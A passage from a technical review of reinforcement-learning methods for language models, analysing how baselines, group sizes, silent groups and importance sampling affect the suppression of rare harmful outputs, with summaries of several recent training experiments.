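Xu and Ding's method draws one rollout per prompt instead of a group and keeps a running estimate of each prompt's success rate. The estimate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ counts successes and $\beta$ counts failures. Before adding a new result, the method multiplies both counts by a factor between 0.875 and 0.96, so older results count for less and the estimate reflects roughly the last 8 to 25 rollouts. The factor is lower if the policy has changed a lot since it last answered the prompt. Each rollout's baseline is the estimate from before that rollout, so the two are independent.

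A group mean uses only rollouts from the current policy, but it uses few of them and is recomputed from scratch at every step. The running estimate varies less but is slightly out of date. It also avoids most cases where a group gives no gradient because all its rollouts get the same reward, since an acceptable rollout still has a small positive advantage if the prompt recently produced a failure.

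Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Their method used 2,048 prompts per batch with one rollout each, while GRPO used 256 prompts with eight rollouts each. On five competition benchmarks, a majority vote over 32 answers was 63.8% accurate with their method and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of a single answer, which the training reward measures, was 56.0% with their method and 55.7% with GRPO. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell sharply when they removed the running estimate. That version still subtracted the batch's average reward, so the comparison shows the value of knowing each prompt's difficulty but provides little evidence about training without a baseline.

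The memory is far too short for rare failures. If $p$ is one in a thousand, 25 rollouts contain a failure about 2.5% of the time, and the estimate is usually close to 1. The method also chooses prompts in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)} + 0.05$, where $\hat v$ is the estimated success rate. A prompt with $\hat v = 1$ is chosen one-eleventh as often as a prompt with $\hat v = 0.5$. This raises average accuracy efficiently, but it reduces the number of rollouts on the prompts where the remaining failures are rare.

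### What the baseline does to a rare failure

These experiments measure average performance, which a rare failure barely affects. A better baseline's effect on the failure itself can be calculated for an idealised policy. Suppose there is one prompt and many possible outputs, each with its own logit. One output is harmful, with probability $p$ and a reward of 0. All the others are acceptable and have a reward of 1.

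In a softmax policy, a rollout with advantage $A$ moves the logit of the sampled output by $A$ times one minus its probability. It moves every other logit by $-A$ times that output's probability. Leaving out the learning rate, the harmful logit therefore moves by

- $-b(1-p)$ if the rollout is harmful, which has probability $p$;
- $-p(1-b)$ if the rollout is acceptable, which has probability $1-p$.

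The mean of these two updates is $-p(1-p)$ for every value of $b$, the same expected push as in the one-parameter policy. The variance is

$$p(1-p)(b-p)^2,$$

and the relative error of a single rollout is $|b-p|/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The table shows the case of 1,000 equally likely outputs, so that $p = 10^{-3}$. Its last column gives the variance of the whole gradient, added up over all 1,000 logits, relative to the first row.

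| Baseline | Push from a failure | Push from an acceptable rollout | Relative error, harmful logit | Variance of whole gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 (average reward) | −0.998 | −0.000001 | 32 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.899 | −0.0001 | 28 | 11 |
| 0.5 | −0.4995 | −0.0005 | 16 | 250 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.03 | 1,000 |

With the average reward as the baseline, nearly all the suppression comes from the one rollout in a thousand that fails, as a single large push. With a baseline of zero, every acceptable rollout raises the logit of the sampled output and lowers all the others, including the harmful one. Suppression of the harmful logit then arrives as a steady trickle, and no failure needs to occur. (Zero is special only because it is the reward for harm. If harmful outputs scored −1, the baseline would have to be near −1.)

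This does not make suppression any faster, even though it seems to avoid the sampling problem, because the baseline does not change the expected update. In a run of 200 steps with 4,096 rollouts each, a failure probability $p$ of one in a million, $\eta = 1$ and a baseline of zero, training would almost certainly lower the harmful logit by about 0.0002, which would reduce $p$ by 0.02%.

A baseline of zero also moves noise onto the acceptable outputs. The variance of the whole gradient is a thousand times larger, and nearly all of it falls on those outputs. In a step of 64 rollouts, about 94% of the acceptable outputs are not sampled, and the update lowers each of their logits by the same amount as the harmful output's. On average, a good output recovers this loss when it is eventually sampled and rewarded, while the harmful output does not. But until one of them is sampled, training treats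 a rare good output and a rare harmful output the same way, so a low baseline adds no information about which outputs are harmful.

The noise can also affect the failure probability itself, because $p$ depends on all the logits, not only the harmful one. In the table every output is equally likely, so this effect cancels out. Suppose instead that one acceptable output has a probability of 90%, another has 9.9% and the harmful output has 0.1%. With a baseline of zero, sampling the 9.9% output sharply lowers the logit of the 90% output. This shifts probability to the other outputs, including the harmful one, and $\log p$ rises by $0.72\,\eta$ for small $\eta$. Sampling the 90% output lowers $\log p$ by $0.08\,\eta$. The relative error of the change in $\log p$ is then about 132 per rollout, compared with 32 for the average-reward baseline. This uneven case is probably more realistic, because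 language models choose each token from a few likely candidates. Training with a baseline of zero would also tend to produce this unevenness, since random reinforcement makes equally likely outputs unequal.

The minimum-variance baseline takes all the logits into account, so it usually stays close to the average reward. It is 0.999 in the even case and 0.99 in the uneven one. It falls far below that average only when a single acceptable output has nearly all the probability. For example, it is about 0.5 when one acceptable output has 99.8% of the probability and another acceptable output and the harmful one have 0.1% each. When there are only two outputs, it equals $p$ and the variance is zero.

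Shrinkage lowers the baseline too little to matter here. If all four rollouts on a prompt are acceptable, then with a batch average of 0.6 and $\lambda$ of 0.2, the baseline is 0.92 instead of 1. Each acceptable rollout then has an advantage of 0.08, so the group now contributes to the gradient, but the relative error for the harmful logit is still about 29. In a batch where nearly every prompt is already safe, the batch average is also close to 1 and this small effect vanishes.

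### Committal updates

Two baselines that give the same variance can lead a policy to different outputs. Chung and colleagues showed this with natural policy gradient, which divides each sampled reward by the probability of its output. They set up a choice among three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and gave the best one a starting probability of 0.6%. They compared baselines of $b^* + 0.5$ and $b^* - 0.5$, which give the same variance because the variance is a quadratic centred on $b^*$. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best output. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some runs settled on the output worth 0.7.

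Chung and colleagues call the second pattern *committal* behaviour. When the baseline is low, most sampled outputs have a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has done. A high baseline makes repetition less likely and keeps the policy trying alternatives. Some runs at $b^*$ itself also settled on the wrong output. Chung and colleagues prove that, in a problem of this kind, training with the minimum-variance baseline can lead permanently to an inferior policy, while training with a baseline that has a larger variance is certain to find the best one. Their explanation is that the sign of the advantage matters more than its variance. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards raises the probability of the best output whichever output is sampled.

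A negative baseline shows the danger most clearly, because it gives even a zero-reward output a positive advantage. In a two-output problem with a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended on the worse output, depending on the learning rate. Chung and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained an agent to find goals in a small maze. Policies with lower baselines lost their randomness sooner, and with the lowest baseline the agent got stuck without reaching any goal.

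Their formula for the variance in the two-output problem is $(b-p)^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is again the probability of the worse output. This is the square of the relative error calculated above, because natural policy gradient in effect scales the expected push up to a constant size.

Mei and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that, with an average-reward baseline and a suitable learning rate, natural policy gradient is certain to converge to the best output, at a rate of order $1/t$. Without a baseline, it can settle permanently on an inferior one. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which is unbounded in both cases. Suppose the policy samples the same output repeatedly. Without a baseline, the combined probability of all the others falls exponentially, fast enough that they may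 never appear again. With the baseline, the average reward approaches the reward of the repeated output, so that output's advantage shrinks and the others lose probability no faster than $1/t$, which is slow enough that every output eventually comes up again.

The policy can take a long time to reach the best output. In one of their simulations, it started with 88% of the probability on an output worth 0.95 and took about 8 million updates to move on to the best output, worth 0.97.

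The same guarantee that makes the probability of a neglected good output fall slowly, so that it can still be sampled, also makes the probability of rare harmful outputs fall slowly. A method that commits more readily would eliminate both sooner. That might be acceptable where the policy is already nearly safe and one response is obviously right, such as refusing to help build a weapon. On ordinary prompts, it would remove much of the variety in the model's good answers. The proofs also assume a separate logit for each output and a method that hardly anyone uses to train language models. Under the ordinary policy gradient, as Chung and colleagues note, the variance stays bounded, and a committed policy can in principle recover, though perhaps very slowly.

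*CoRPO* (2025) applies the argument about aggressiveness to language models and points out a risk in using the group mean as the baseline. If rewards are graded rather than 0 or 1, a wrong output can have a positive advantage merely because the rest of its group did worse. Training could then reinforce the mildest harmful rollouts on a prompt where most rollouts are harmful. This is not a concern when failures are rare, because the group mean is close to the top of the scale and any harmful output falls well below it.

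### An experiment with a lower baseline

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, came close to testing a low baseline on language models. They wanted a model to learn from problems it already solves reliably, where GRPO usually produces silent groups. They selected about 4,300 mathematics problems on which all eight of the model's initial answers were correct. One remedy they tried, *zero-padding*, adds $k$ imaginary rewards of zero to a silent group before computing the mean and standard deviation. With eight correct rollouts, this lowers the baseline from 1 to $8/(8+k)$. After division by the standard deviation, each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.33 for $k = 1$ and 0.97 for $k = 8$.

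They tested the resulting models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Average of eight benchmarks | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 67.2 | 13.1 |
| GRPO | 38.7 | 70.6 | 27.4 |
| Padding, $k=1$ | 36.6 | 68.2 | 19.3 |
| Padding, $k=2$ | 32.9 | 62.8 | 11.9 |
| Padding, $k=3$ | 35.9 | 67.2 | 23.1 |
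| Padding, $k=8$ | 32.4 | 62.2 | 3.7 |

On the larger model, every amount of padding did worse overall than plain GRPO, with the largest losses in mathematics. All the padded versions did slightly better than GRPO on one test of instruction following. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, padding raised the average from 28.9 for GRPO to 29.2 for $k=2$ and 30.7 for $k=3$. Yang and colleagues conclude that padding restores the size of the training signal without adding information, since every correct rollout in a group gets the same advantage. The losses on the larger model fit the calculation above, in which a low baseline adds a lot of noise among acceptable outputs. The gains on the smaller model show either that this noise is not always harmful or that differences of a point or two between runs are partly chance.

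With plain GRPO, the 4B model could learn from these problems only when a group happened to contain a wrong answer, and it still improved by three points. This suggests that the model learned more from occasional sampled failures than from constant reinforcement of its successes.

Unlike a pure change of baseline, padding changes the expected gradient, because it applies only to groups without a failure and so makes the baseline depend on the rollouts it is used to assess. In the idealised policy, padding increases the expected push on a rare harmful logit by about 13% for $k=1$ and 39% for $k=8$, a small gain for so much extra noise. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a more cautious version of padding. To limit the bias, it adds imaginary rewards only when silent groups become too common, and never more of them than there are real rollouts.

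The experiment is indirect evidence about safety. At $k=2$ and $k=8$, the 4B model made more mistakes on MATH-500 than it had before any training, so reinforcing correct answers did not reliably suppress wrong ones even within mathematics. But those were common mistakes on new problems, and Yang and colleagues did not measure harmful outputs or failures with a probability of one in a thousand or less. Padding could have made such failures rarer on the training problems while lowering accuracy elsewhere. Testing this would require drawing many thousands of rollouts on the same prompts before and after training and counting the failures.

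## The view that more samples per prompt help

A baseline can only reweight rollouts already drawn. Another proposal is to draw more rollouts per prompt, since a larger group is more likely to contain a failure. Researchers disagree about group size. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) cites one study that found two rollouts per prompt sufficient and another that recommends very large groups. For rare failures, the total number of rollouts matters far more than how they are divided among prompts. The one exception comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

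### Silent groups

The case for larger groups starts from the way group-relative methods use rewards. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) showed that their gradient estimate is a *U-statistic*, which is an average of some function over all the pairs (or larger subsets) in a sample. For RLOO, the estimate from one group can be rewritten as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j),$$

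where $s_i$ is the score of rollout $i$. Two rollouts with the same reward contribute nothing. A group of eight with one failure has 28 pairs, of which seven contribute, and a group of eight acceptable rollouts has none that do.

A group therefore provides no learning signal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, this probability is 0.8% for a prompt on which the model fails half the time, 43% at $p = 0.1$ and 99.2% at $p = 0.001$.

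Bay and Yearick estimated the share of silent groups on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, from the number of correct answers Llama-3.1-8B gave in 64 attempts at each. The share was 44% for groups of eight, 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. They also say that 11.2% of the problems would be silent at any group size, because the model got all 64 attempts right or all 64 wrong. This treats measured success rates of 0% and 100% as exact. A problem with a failure probability of 0.001 has a 94% chance of 64 correct answers in a row, so the problems that look permanently silent include the ones with rare failures.

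Bay and Yearick also used their identity, by which GRPO's update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, to work out how large a group should be. That standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are acceptable. Averaging this over $k$ gives the expected update for any group size, which they compare with the update from an extremely large group. To come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the large-group update, a group needs roughly

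$$G \ge \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}.$$

Reaching 95% of the large-group update takes 11 rollouts for a prompt that fails half the time and 69 for one that fails 5% of the time. The formula gives too few rollouts when $p$ is close to zero, because it underestimates the effect of silent groups. At $p = 0.001$ it gives about 2,500, while the exact calculation gives about 3,350. A group of eight achieves only 8% of the large-group update on such a prompt, and a group of 64 achieves 25%.

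These percentages make small groups look worse than they are, because they are relative to the large-group update, which is 32 times the ordinary expected gradient at $p = 0.001$.

### The same budget in larger groups

Training with 64 rollouts per prompt instead of 8, on the same number of prompts, takes eight times as much compute and produces eight times as many failures. Sampling eight times as many prompts would do the same. To isolate the effect of group size, we have to hold the total number of rollouts fixed. The table uses the run from the earlier calculation, with 819,200 rollouts and a failure probability that stays at 0.001 on every prompt. This run samples 819 failures on average, whatever the group size.

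| Group size | Groups drawn | Silent groups | Groups with a failure | GRPO's expected push on the harmful logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 409,600 | 99.8% | 819 | 1.0$p$ |
| 8 | 102,400 | 99.2% | 816 | 2.6$p$ |
| 64 | 12,800 | 93.8% | 794 | 7.8$p$ |
| 512 | 1,600 | 59.9% | 641 | 20$p$ |

Larger groups are much more likely to contain a failure, but there are fewer of them, and the two effects nearly cancel. The number of groups with a failure falls slightly, because some large groups contain several failures. Under RLOO the expected push is about $p$ in every row, so changing the group size does not produce more rare failures or suppress them faster.

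With GRPO, by contrast, larger groups do suppress rare failures faster for the same number of rollouts, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This division multiplies the push on a rare failure by about three in groups of eight and by about eight in groups of 64.

A higher learning rate would also increase the push, but on every prompt. Going from 8 to 64 rollouts under GRPO triples the push on a failure with $p = 0.001$ but raises it by only about 7% on an evenly split prompt. Larger groups therefore shift the training signal towards rare failures, and equally towards rare successes. Bay and Yearick measured this shift on the Big-Math difficulties. Assuming very large groups, problems the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time accounted for 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were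 14.3% and 17.0%, so most of the shift disappeared.

The division makes each push larger but not more frequent. About 800 groups supply the pushes whether each group has 8 or 64 rollouts, so the relative error stays near 3.5%. Larger groups also do not prevent the eventual $1/t$ slowdown. Going from 8 to 64 rollouts only delays it until $p$ has fallen further, by a factor of less than ten.

### An optimal group size

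Larger groups have another benefit, which the count of failures leaves out. They give a more accurate baseline. They also have a cost, because a fixed budget then covers fewer prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, weighed one against the other. For a step that samples $B$ prompts with $G$ rollouts each, and so uses $N = BG$ rollouts, they proved that the mean squared error of the RLOO gradient is

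$$\frac{c_1 G}{N} + \frac{c_2}{N} + \frac{c_3}{N(G-1)}.$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the expected gradient differs from prompt to prompt. Its term grows with $G$, since larger groups leave room for fewer prompts. The noise that would remain even with a perfect baseline is $c_2$, and it depends only on the total number of rollouts. The extra noise from estimating the baseline with $G-1$ other rollouts is $c_3$, and its term shrinks as the group grows. The error is smallest at

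$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

Gong and colleagues measured the constants on models partway through training. The ratio $c_3/c_1$ was between 7 and 41 on three synthetic reasoning tasks, 291 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 507 on a harder mathematics collection. The corresponding optimal group sizes are about 4 to 7, 18 and 24. But the error changes little around the optimum. With the constants for GSM8K, the error is about 4% above the minimum for a group of eight and about 10% above for a group of 64. Only very small groups are much worse, with an error 73% above the minimum for a group of two.

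They then built a training method that re-estimates the best group size every 50 steps from a separate pilot sample. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, it reached an average of 45.1% on ten benchmarks, compared with these results for fixed group sizes:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 40.8% | 43.7% | 44.2% | 41.4% | 44.5% |

The adaptive method performed best but took 7% to 10% more training time. However, the theory does not explain the drop at 32, so chance differences between runs may be as large as three points. The adaptive method also generally performed best in the smaller experiments, which averaged results over five runs.

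The trade-off almost vanishes when the failure is rare. Suppose one prompt in a hundred can elicit the harm, with $p = 0.001$ on those prompts, and all of them act on the harmful logit of the one-parameter policy. The best group size for estimating the push on that logit is two or three, but the error is only about 1% higher with a group of eight and about 6% higher with a group of 64, because nearly all of it comes from the $c_2$ term, which only more rollouts can reduce.

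Baseline noise affects the acceptable outputs. If a group of two contains a failure, RLOO penalises it and gives the other rollout an advantage of +1, which strongly reinforces whatever acceptable answer happened to be sampled. In a group of 64, the same reinforcement is spread over 63 answers. Larger groups therefore penalise a rare failure with less effect on each acceptable answer, but they do not make the failure turn up any sooner.

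The adaptive method cannot adjust to failures that its pilot sample misses. Gong and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a small pilot can miss rare types of prompt that account for much of the variation between prompts. They also analysed only estimators that subtract the mean, so their optimum does not include the benefit that large groups get from GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

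### Discarding groups and reweighting them

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This gives every update a full batch of mixed groups, but it does not reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a failure. At $p = 0.001$ and $G = 8$, training has to draw about 125 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, for each group it keeps. With groups of 64, it has to draw only about 16 groups, but these still contain about 1,000 rollouts. If every prompt had this failure probability, filling a batch of 512 groups of 8 would take about 514,000 rollouts. The budget of 819,200 rollouts would then be enough for about one and a half updates instead of 200.

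Those updates would be much larger, because DAPO averages over only the kept groups, so silent groups no longer dilute the average. Discarding the silent groups in effect raises the learning rate for the remaining failures. In a realistic mixture of prompts, most of the kept groups would come from prompts with common failures, since a prompt that fails half the time produces a mixed group 99% of the time, while a prompt with $p = 0.001$ produces one only 0.8% of the time.

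In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO learned fastest per step but drew 3.5 times as many rollouts as GRPO or Dr. GRPO. They trained 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own single parameter, for 150 steps with groups of eight. GRPO raised the success rate of the hardest quarter to 99% and Dr. GRPO to 88%, and DAPO reached those levels sooner. Comparing the methods per step favours DAPO because it ignores the extra rollouts, and generating rollouts usually takes more compute than any other part of this kind of training. As the policy improved, the share of silent groups rose towards one, so filling a batch would take more and more rollouts.

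Even a mixed group may lack the output that matters. Plyusov and colleagues were worried about losing rare correct solutions. If one kind of correct solution has probability $\tau$, the chance that a group has mixed rewards but does not contain that solution is

$$(1-\tau)^G - (1-p-\tau)^G - p^G.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this probability is 49% with two rollouts, 92% with eight, 72% with 32 and 28% with 128. Small groups often produce no learning signal and so leave the policy unchanged, while very large ones usually contain the rare solution. Groups of intermediate size tend to reinforce the common solutions and make the rare one less likely.

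Their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B fit this pattern. As the group size rose from 2 to 32, the share of mathematics problems that the trained model solved in a single attempt rose from 36.2% to 39.2%. The share solved at least once in 256 attempts was 70.5% before training. After training, it was 75.0% with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32.

The same formula, with harmful and acceptable outputs exchanged, applies to a rare harm on a prompt that also has more common failures. Suppose 10% of rollouts fail, but one rollout in 10,000 fails in the most dangerous way. With eight rollouts, 57% of groups are mixed and lack the dangerous output. With 64 rollouts, the figure is 99%. The larger groups almost eliminate silent groups, yet nearly every update still contains no direct penalty on the worst failure. A low share of silent groups is therefore weak evidence that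 training has covered the failures a developer cares about most.

F-GRPO protects rare solutions by multiplying all the advantages in a group by $(1-\hat q)^\gamma$, where $\hat q$ is the share of acceptable rollouts in the group. This reduces the influence of prompts that the model already answers well. With Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight, it raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt from 37.3% to 38.6%, and the share solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. The 70.3% result matches ordinary GRPO with groups of 32, but uses a quarter of the rollouts. Across nine combinations of model and training method, the share solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 3.9 points.

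This weight has the wrong effect for rare failures. A group with one failure in eight has $\hat q = 7/8$, so with $\gamma = 1$ the weight is 1/8. It cuts the single failure's advantage from −2.65 to −0.33, a third of the −1 that RLOO would give. Plyusov and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.5$ in seven of the nine cases, which gives a weight of 0.35 and an advantage of −0.94. This is close to RLOO's value, so even the milder setting cancels the benefit of GRPO's division. Safety training would instead need to give more weight to prompts where nearly every rollout is acceptable.

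### Prompts that the model already answers well

Developers who train models to solve maths problems have a similar difficulty with *saturated* prompts, which the model nearly always answers correctly. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, drew 128 answers to each of 7,500 training problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model answered 2,455 problems correctly every time and made between one and seven mistakes on another 2,147. They trained the model on those 2,147 problems using Dr. GRPO with groups of 16 answers, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks went from 40.6% to 40.7%.

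Silent groups can explain only part of this result. With one to seven mistakes in 128, between 12% and 59% of groups of 16 would contain a mistake at the start of training, so the model had plenty of failures to learn from. Four of the five benchmarks were competitions, and correcting occasional mistakes on easier problems may not help much with those. On MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the training problems, accuracy rose by 0.8 points. In the zero-padding experiment, by contrast, plain GRPO gained three points from problems that the model had initially answered correctly eight times out of eight.

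Kim and colleagues got much larger gains from the same 2,147 problems by changing where each rollout started. They took one wrong answer per problem and cut it off at a point from which the model recovered about half the time. They then trained the model to finish the answer correctly from there. Average accuracy rose to 44.5%, slightly higher than after training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty problems. The trained model recovered from misleading beginnings more often, but also became somewhat more likely to depart from correct ones.

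This method makes good use of a rare failure after sampling has found it. Finding the failures took 960,000 rollouts, more than the whole training run in the table above, even though these failures had probabilities of roughly 1% to 5%. If a failure had a probability of one in a million, finding each example would take about a million rollouts.

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, instead changed how half of each group was sampled. For those rollouts, the model chose with equal probability among its few most likely next tokens, excluding any below a minimum probability. These rollouts fail more often, so fewer groups are silent. After training on mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B answered 41.7% of AIME 2025 questions correctly, compared with 26.6% after ordinary GRPO on the same data. The title overstates the problem, though, since ordinary GRPO also improved accuracy,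 which was 21.5% before training.

Whether such sampling would expose a rare harm depends on why the harm is rare. An output that requires ten successive choices, each with a probability of 25%, has a probability of about one in a million. If each choice is between two tokens and the model picks them equally often, the probability rises to about one in a thousand. But if the output depends on a single very unlikely token, the minimum-probability rule excludes it. Liang and colleagues did not reweight the altered rollouts to match the policy's own probabilities, so the gradient is biased. They argue that the bias stays small because the sampling is restricted to likely tokens and PPO limits the step size.

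### Silent groups in safety training

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, may have encountered the same problem in safety training. They tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, refuse harmful requests but still help with harmless ones. Another language model graded the answers. During training, they also gave VibeThinker a system prompt with instructions to refuse dangerous requests, which they removed for the final test.

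Latif and colleagues saw no learning when they trained with GRPO on 30 requests in groups of eight, and they suggest that silent groups were the reason. With the safety prompt in place, all eight rollouts on a harmful request might be clean refusals with the same reward. Each request came up about 80 times in a 300-step run, and once a request's groups went silent, the few remaining mixed groups would dominate the updates. When the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000 requests, the average reward on separate validation requests rose from 0.85 at step 50 to 0.91 at step 150.

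That improvement did not carry over to the test without the safety prompt. The model gave unsafe responses 15.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% before training, a difference well within the margin of error. With smaller training sets the results were worse than before training:

| Training requests | 30 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 21.3% | 23.7% | 19.5% | 17.4% | 16.6% | 15.2% |

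Silent groups alone would have left the model near its starting rate of 15.4%. If the higher rates are real, the mixed groups must have made the model worse, perhaps by overfitting it to a few requests. The runs may also have differed in other ways, since Latif and colleagues did not document matching budgets or random seeds.

*Evolution strategies*, a method without groups, did better on the 30 requests. It makes random changes to the model's parameters, compares the average rewards of the altered copies, and moves the model towards the better ones. It can therefore learn even if each copy gives uniform answers to a given request. With a penalty for moving far from the original parameters, it cut unsafe responses to 9.9%. But it used 90,000 rollouts, while GRPO used 19,200, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of silent groups. Latif and colleagues did not report what fraction of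 GRPO's groups were silent, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

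## The view that failures should be sampled on purpose, and what rare-event simulation says about it

Even with better baselines and larger groups, failures appear in training only as often as the policy produces them. The alternative is to change the sampling so that failures come up often. Specialists in rare-event simulation do this to estimate the chance that a structure collapses or a network goes down. Their theory shows how far deliberate sampling can reduce the number of samples needed, and how it can give misleading estimates.

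### The case for oversampling catastrophes

Adversarial training mixes ordinary training episodes with ones that developers pick because the model might behave especially badly in them. Some AI safety researchers defend this choice as a form of importance sampling. Training works best when the measured loss is a precise estimate of how good the model is. For a model that is usually helpful, much of the uncertainty about its value is about whether it occasionally does something catastrophic, and random episodes reveal very little about that.

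Suppose one catastrophe does as much harm as a million good answers do good, and the failure probability $p$ is either zero or one in 100,000. The model's average value per answer, measured in good answers, is then either 1 or −9. Even at the higher failure probability, 10,000 random rollouts have a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, so they barely help distinguish a useful model from a harmful one.

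The argument for sampling failures on purpose assumes that the worst outcomes are much further from the average than the best ones. Where a model could do an exceptional amount of good, the same reasoning favours training on those situations on purpose too. For example, a model might point out a dangerous security flaw, or warn its developers that another AI system is about to cause a catastrophe. Such a warning could be almost as valuable as the catastrophe would be harmful.

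### Importance sampling and the ideal proposal

Estimating $p$ with a relative error of $\varepsilon$, by counting failures among ordinary rollouts, takes

$$N = \frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

rollouts, or about $100/p$ for an error of 10%. If $p$ is one in 10,000, that is a million rollouts. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the example of a safety-critical system that fails once in a billion runs, which would take 100 billion.

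Importance sampling draws the rollouts from a different distribution, the *proposal* $q$, and gives each one a weight:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,h(y_i), \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $h(y)$ is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the proposal produces an output 5,000 times as often as the policy does, each occurrence counts for 1/5,000 as much. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the policy can. The same weights correct a gradient estimate, where each weight multiplies the product of the rollout's reward and score.

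The weights are easy to compute if the proposal is also a language model, because both probabilities are products of token probabilities. PPO already uses weights of this kind, with a slightly older version of the policy as the proposal. But with a deliberately harmful proposal, PPO's limit on the ratio would discard much of the penalty on sampled failures, because the policy gives many of the harmful tokens a far lower probability than the proposal does.

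The best proposal for estimating $p$ is the policy's own distribution restricted to failures:

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,h(y)}{p}.$$

Every rollout from $q^*$ is harmful and has a weight of exactly $p$, so a single rollout gives the exact value of $p$. Statisticians call $q^*$ the *zero-variance proposal*. Nobody can use it directly, since the weights depend on the unknown $p$, but practical proposals are designed to approximate it. A gradient estimate would still have some noise even with $q^*$, because different failures have different scores.

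An approximation can be far from perfect and still greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed. Suppose $p$ is $10^{-4}$ and the proposal fails half the time, with the same weight for every failure. That weight must be $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for the average over all rollouts to be $10^{-4}$. A sample of 100 rollouts contains about 50 failures, give or take 5, which is a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling needs a million rollouts to be as accurate.

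The saving grows as failures become rarer. If half the rollouts from the proposal still fail when $p$ is $10^{-9}$, and the failures have equal weights, 100 rollouts are still enough. An estimator has *bounded relative error* if a single sample's relative error stays below a fixed limit as $p$ approaches zero. Researchers also use a weaker standard, *logarithmic efficiency*, which lets the number of samples grow as failures become rarer, but more slowly than any power of $1/p$ (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*).

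### Fitting a proposal, and splitting

The *cross-entropy method* finds a proposal by repeated fitting. It requires a family of adjustable distributions and a graded measure of how close each sample came to failing. As Corso and colleagues describe it, each round has four steps:

1. Draw samples from the current proposal and compute their weights.
2. Rank them by how close they came to failing.
3. Treat a fixed fraction of them, such as the worst 10%, as failures for this round, or use the real definition of failure once that many samples meet it.
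4. Adjust the proposal to make those samples more likely, counting each one in proportion to its weight.

The last step minimises a sample estimate of the KL divergence from the ideal proposal to the fitted one. After the early rounds, the fitted proposal produces near misses, and later rounds build on these to produce failures.

*Splitting* keeps the original distribution but runs the simulation in stages. Once some paths have come partway to failure, it discards the others, makes several copies of the paths that got furthest, and continues each copy independently. Repeating this eventually produces failures, and multiplying together the fraction of paths that advance at each stage gives an estimate of $p$. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, describe a closely related method that builds many samples step by step, copying those with large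 weights and dropping those with small ones.

Suppose a failure with $p = 10^{-4}$ requires four stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. With $n$ paths per stage, the squared relative errors of the four estimates add up to about $36/n$. A 10% error therefore requires 3,600 paths per stage, or 14,400 in total, instead of a million with direct sampling. This calculation assumes that all paths reaching a stage are equally likely to go on to fail. A language model writes its output one token at a time, so splitting could restart it from any partial answer. The failure-prefix method that Kim and colleagues used on mathematics problems resembles a single stage of splitting, though they used it for training rather than estimation.

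Both methods need a useful measure of how close a sample is to failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) rejected the cross-entropy method and a form of splitting because they could observe only whether an agent had failed. Nearly all samples therefore looked equally safe, and there were no near misses to build on. A reward model that gives graded scores could provide this measure, but only if it scores outputs that are partway to the harm lower than outputs that are nowhere near it.

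### Estimating the failure rates of trained agents

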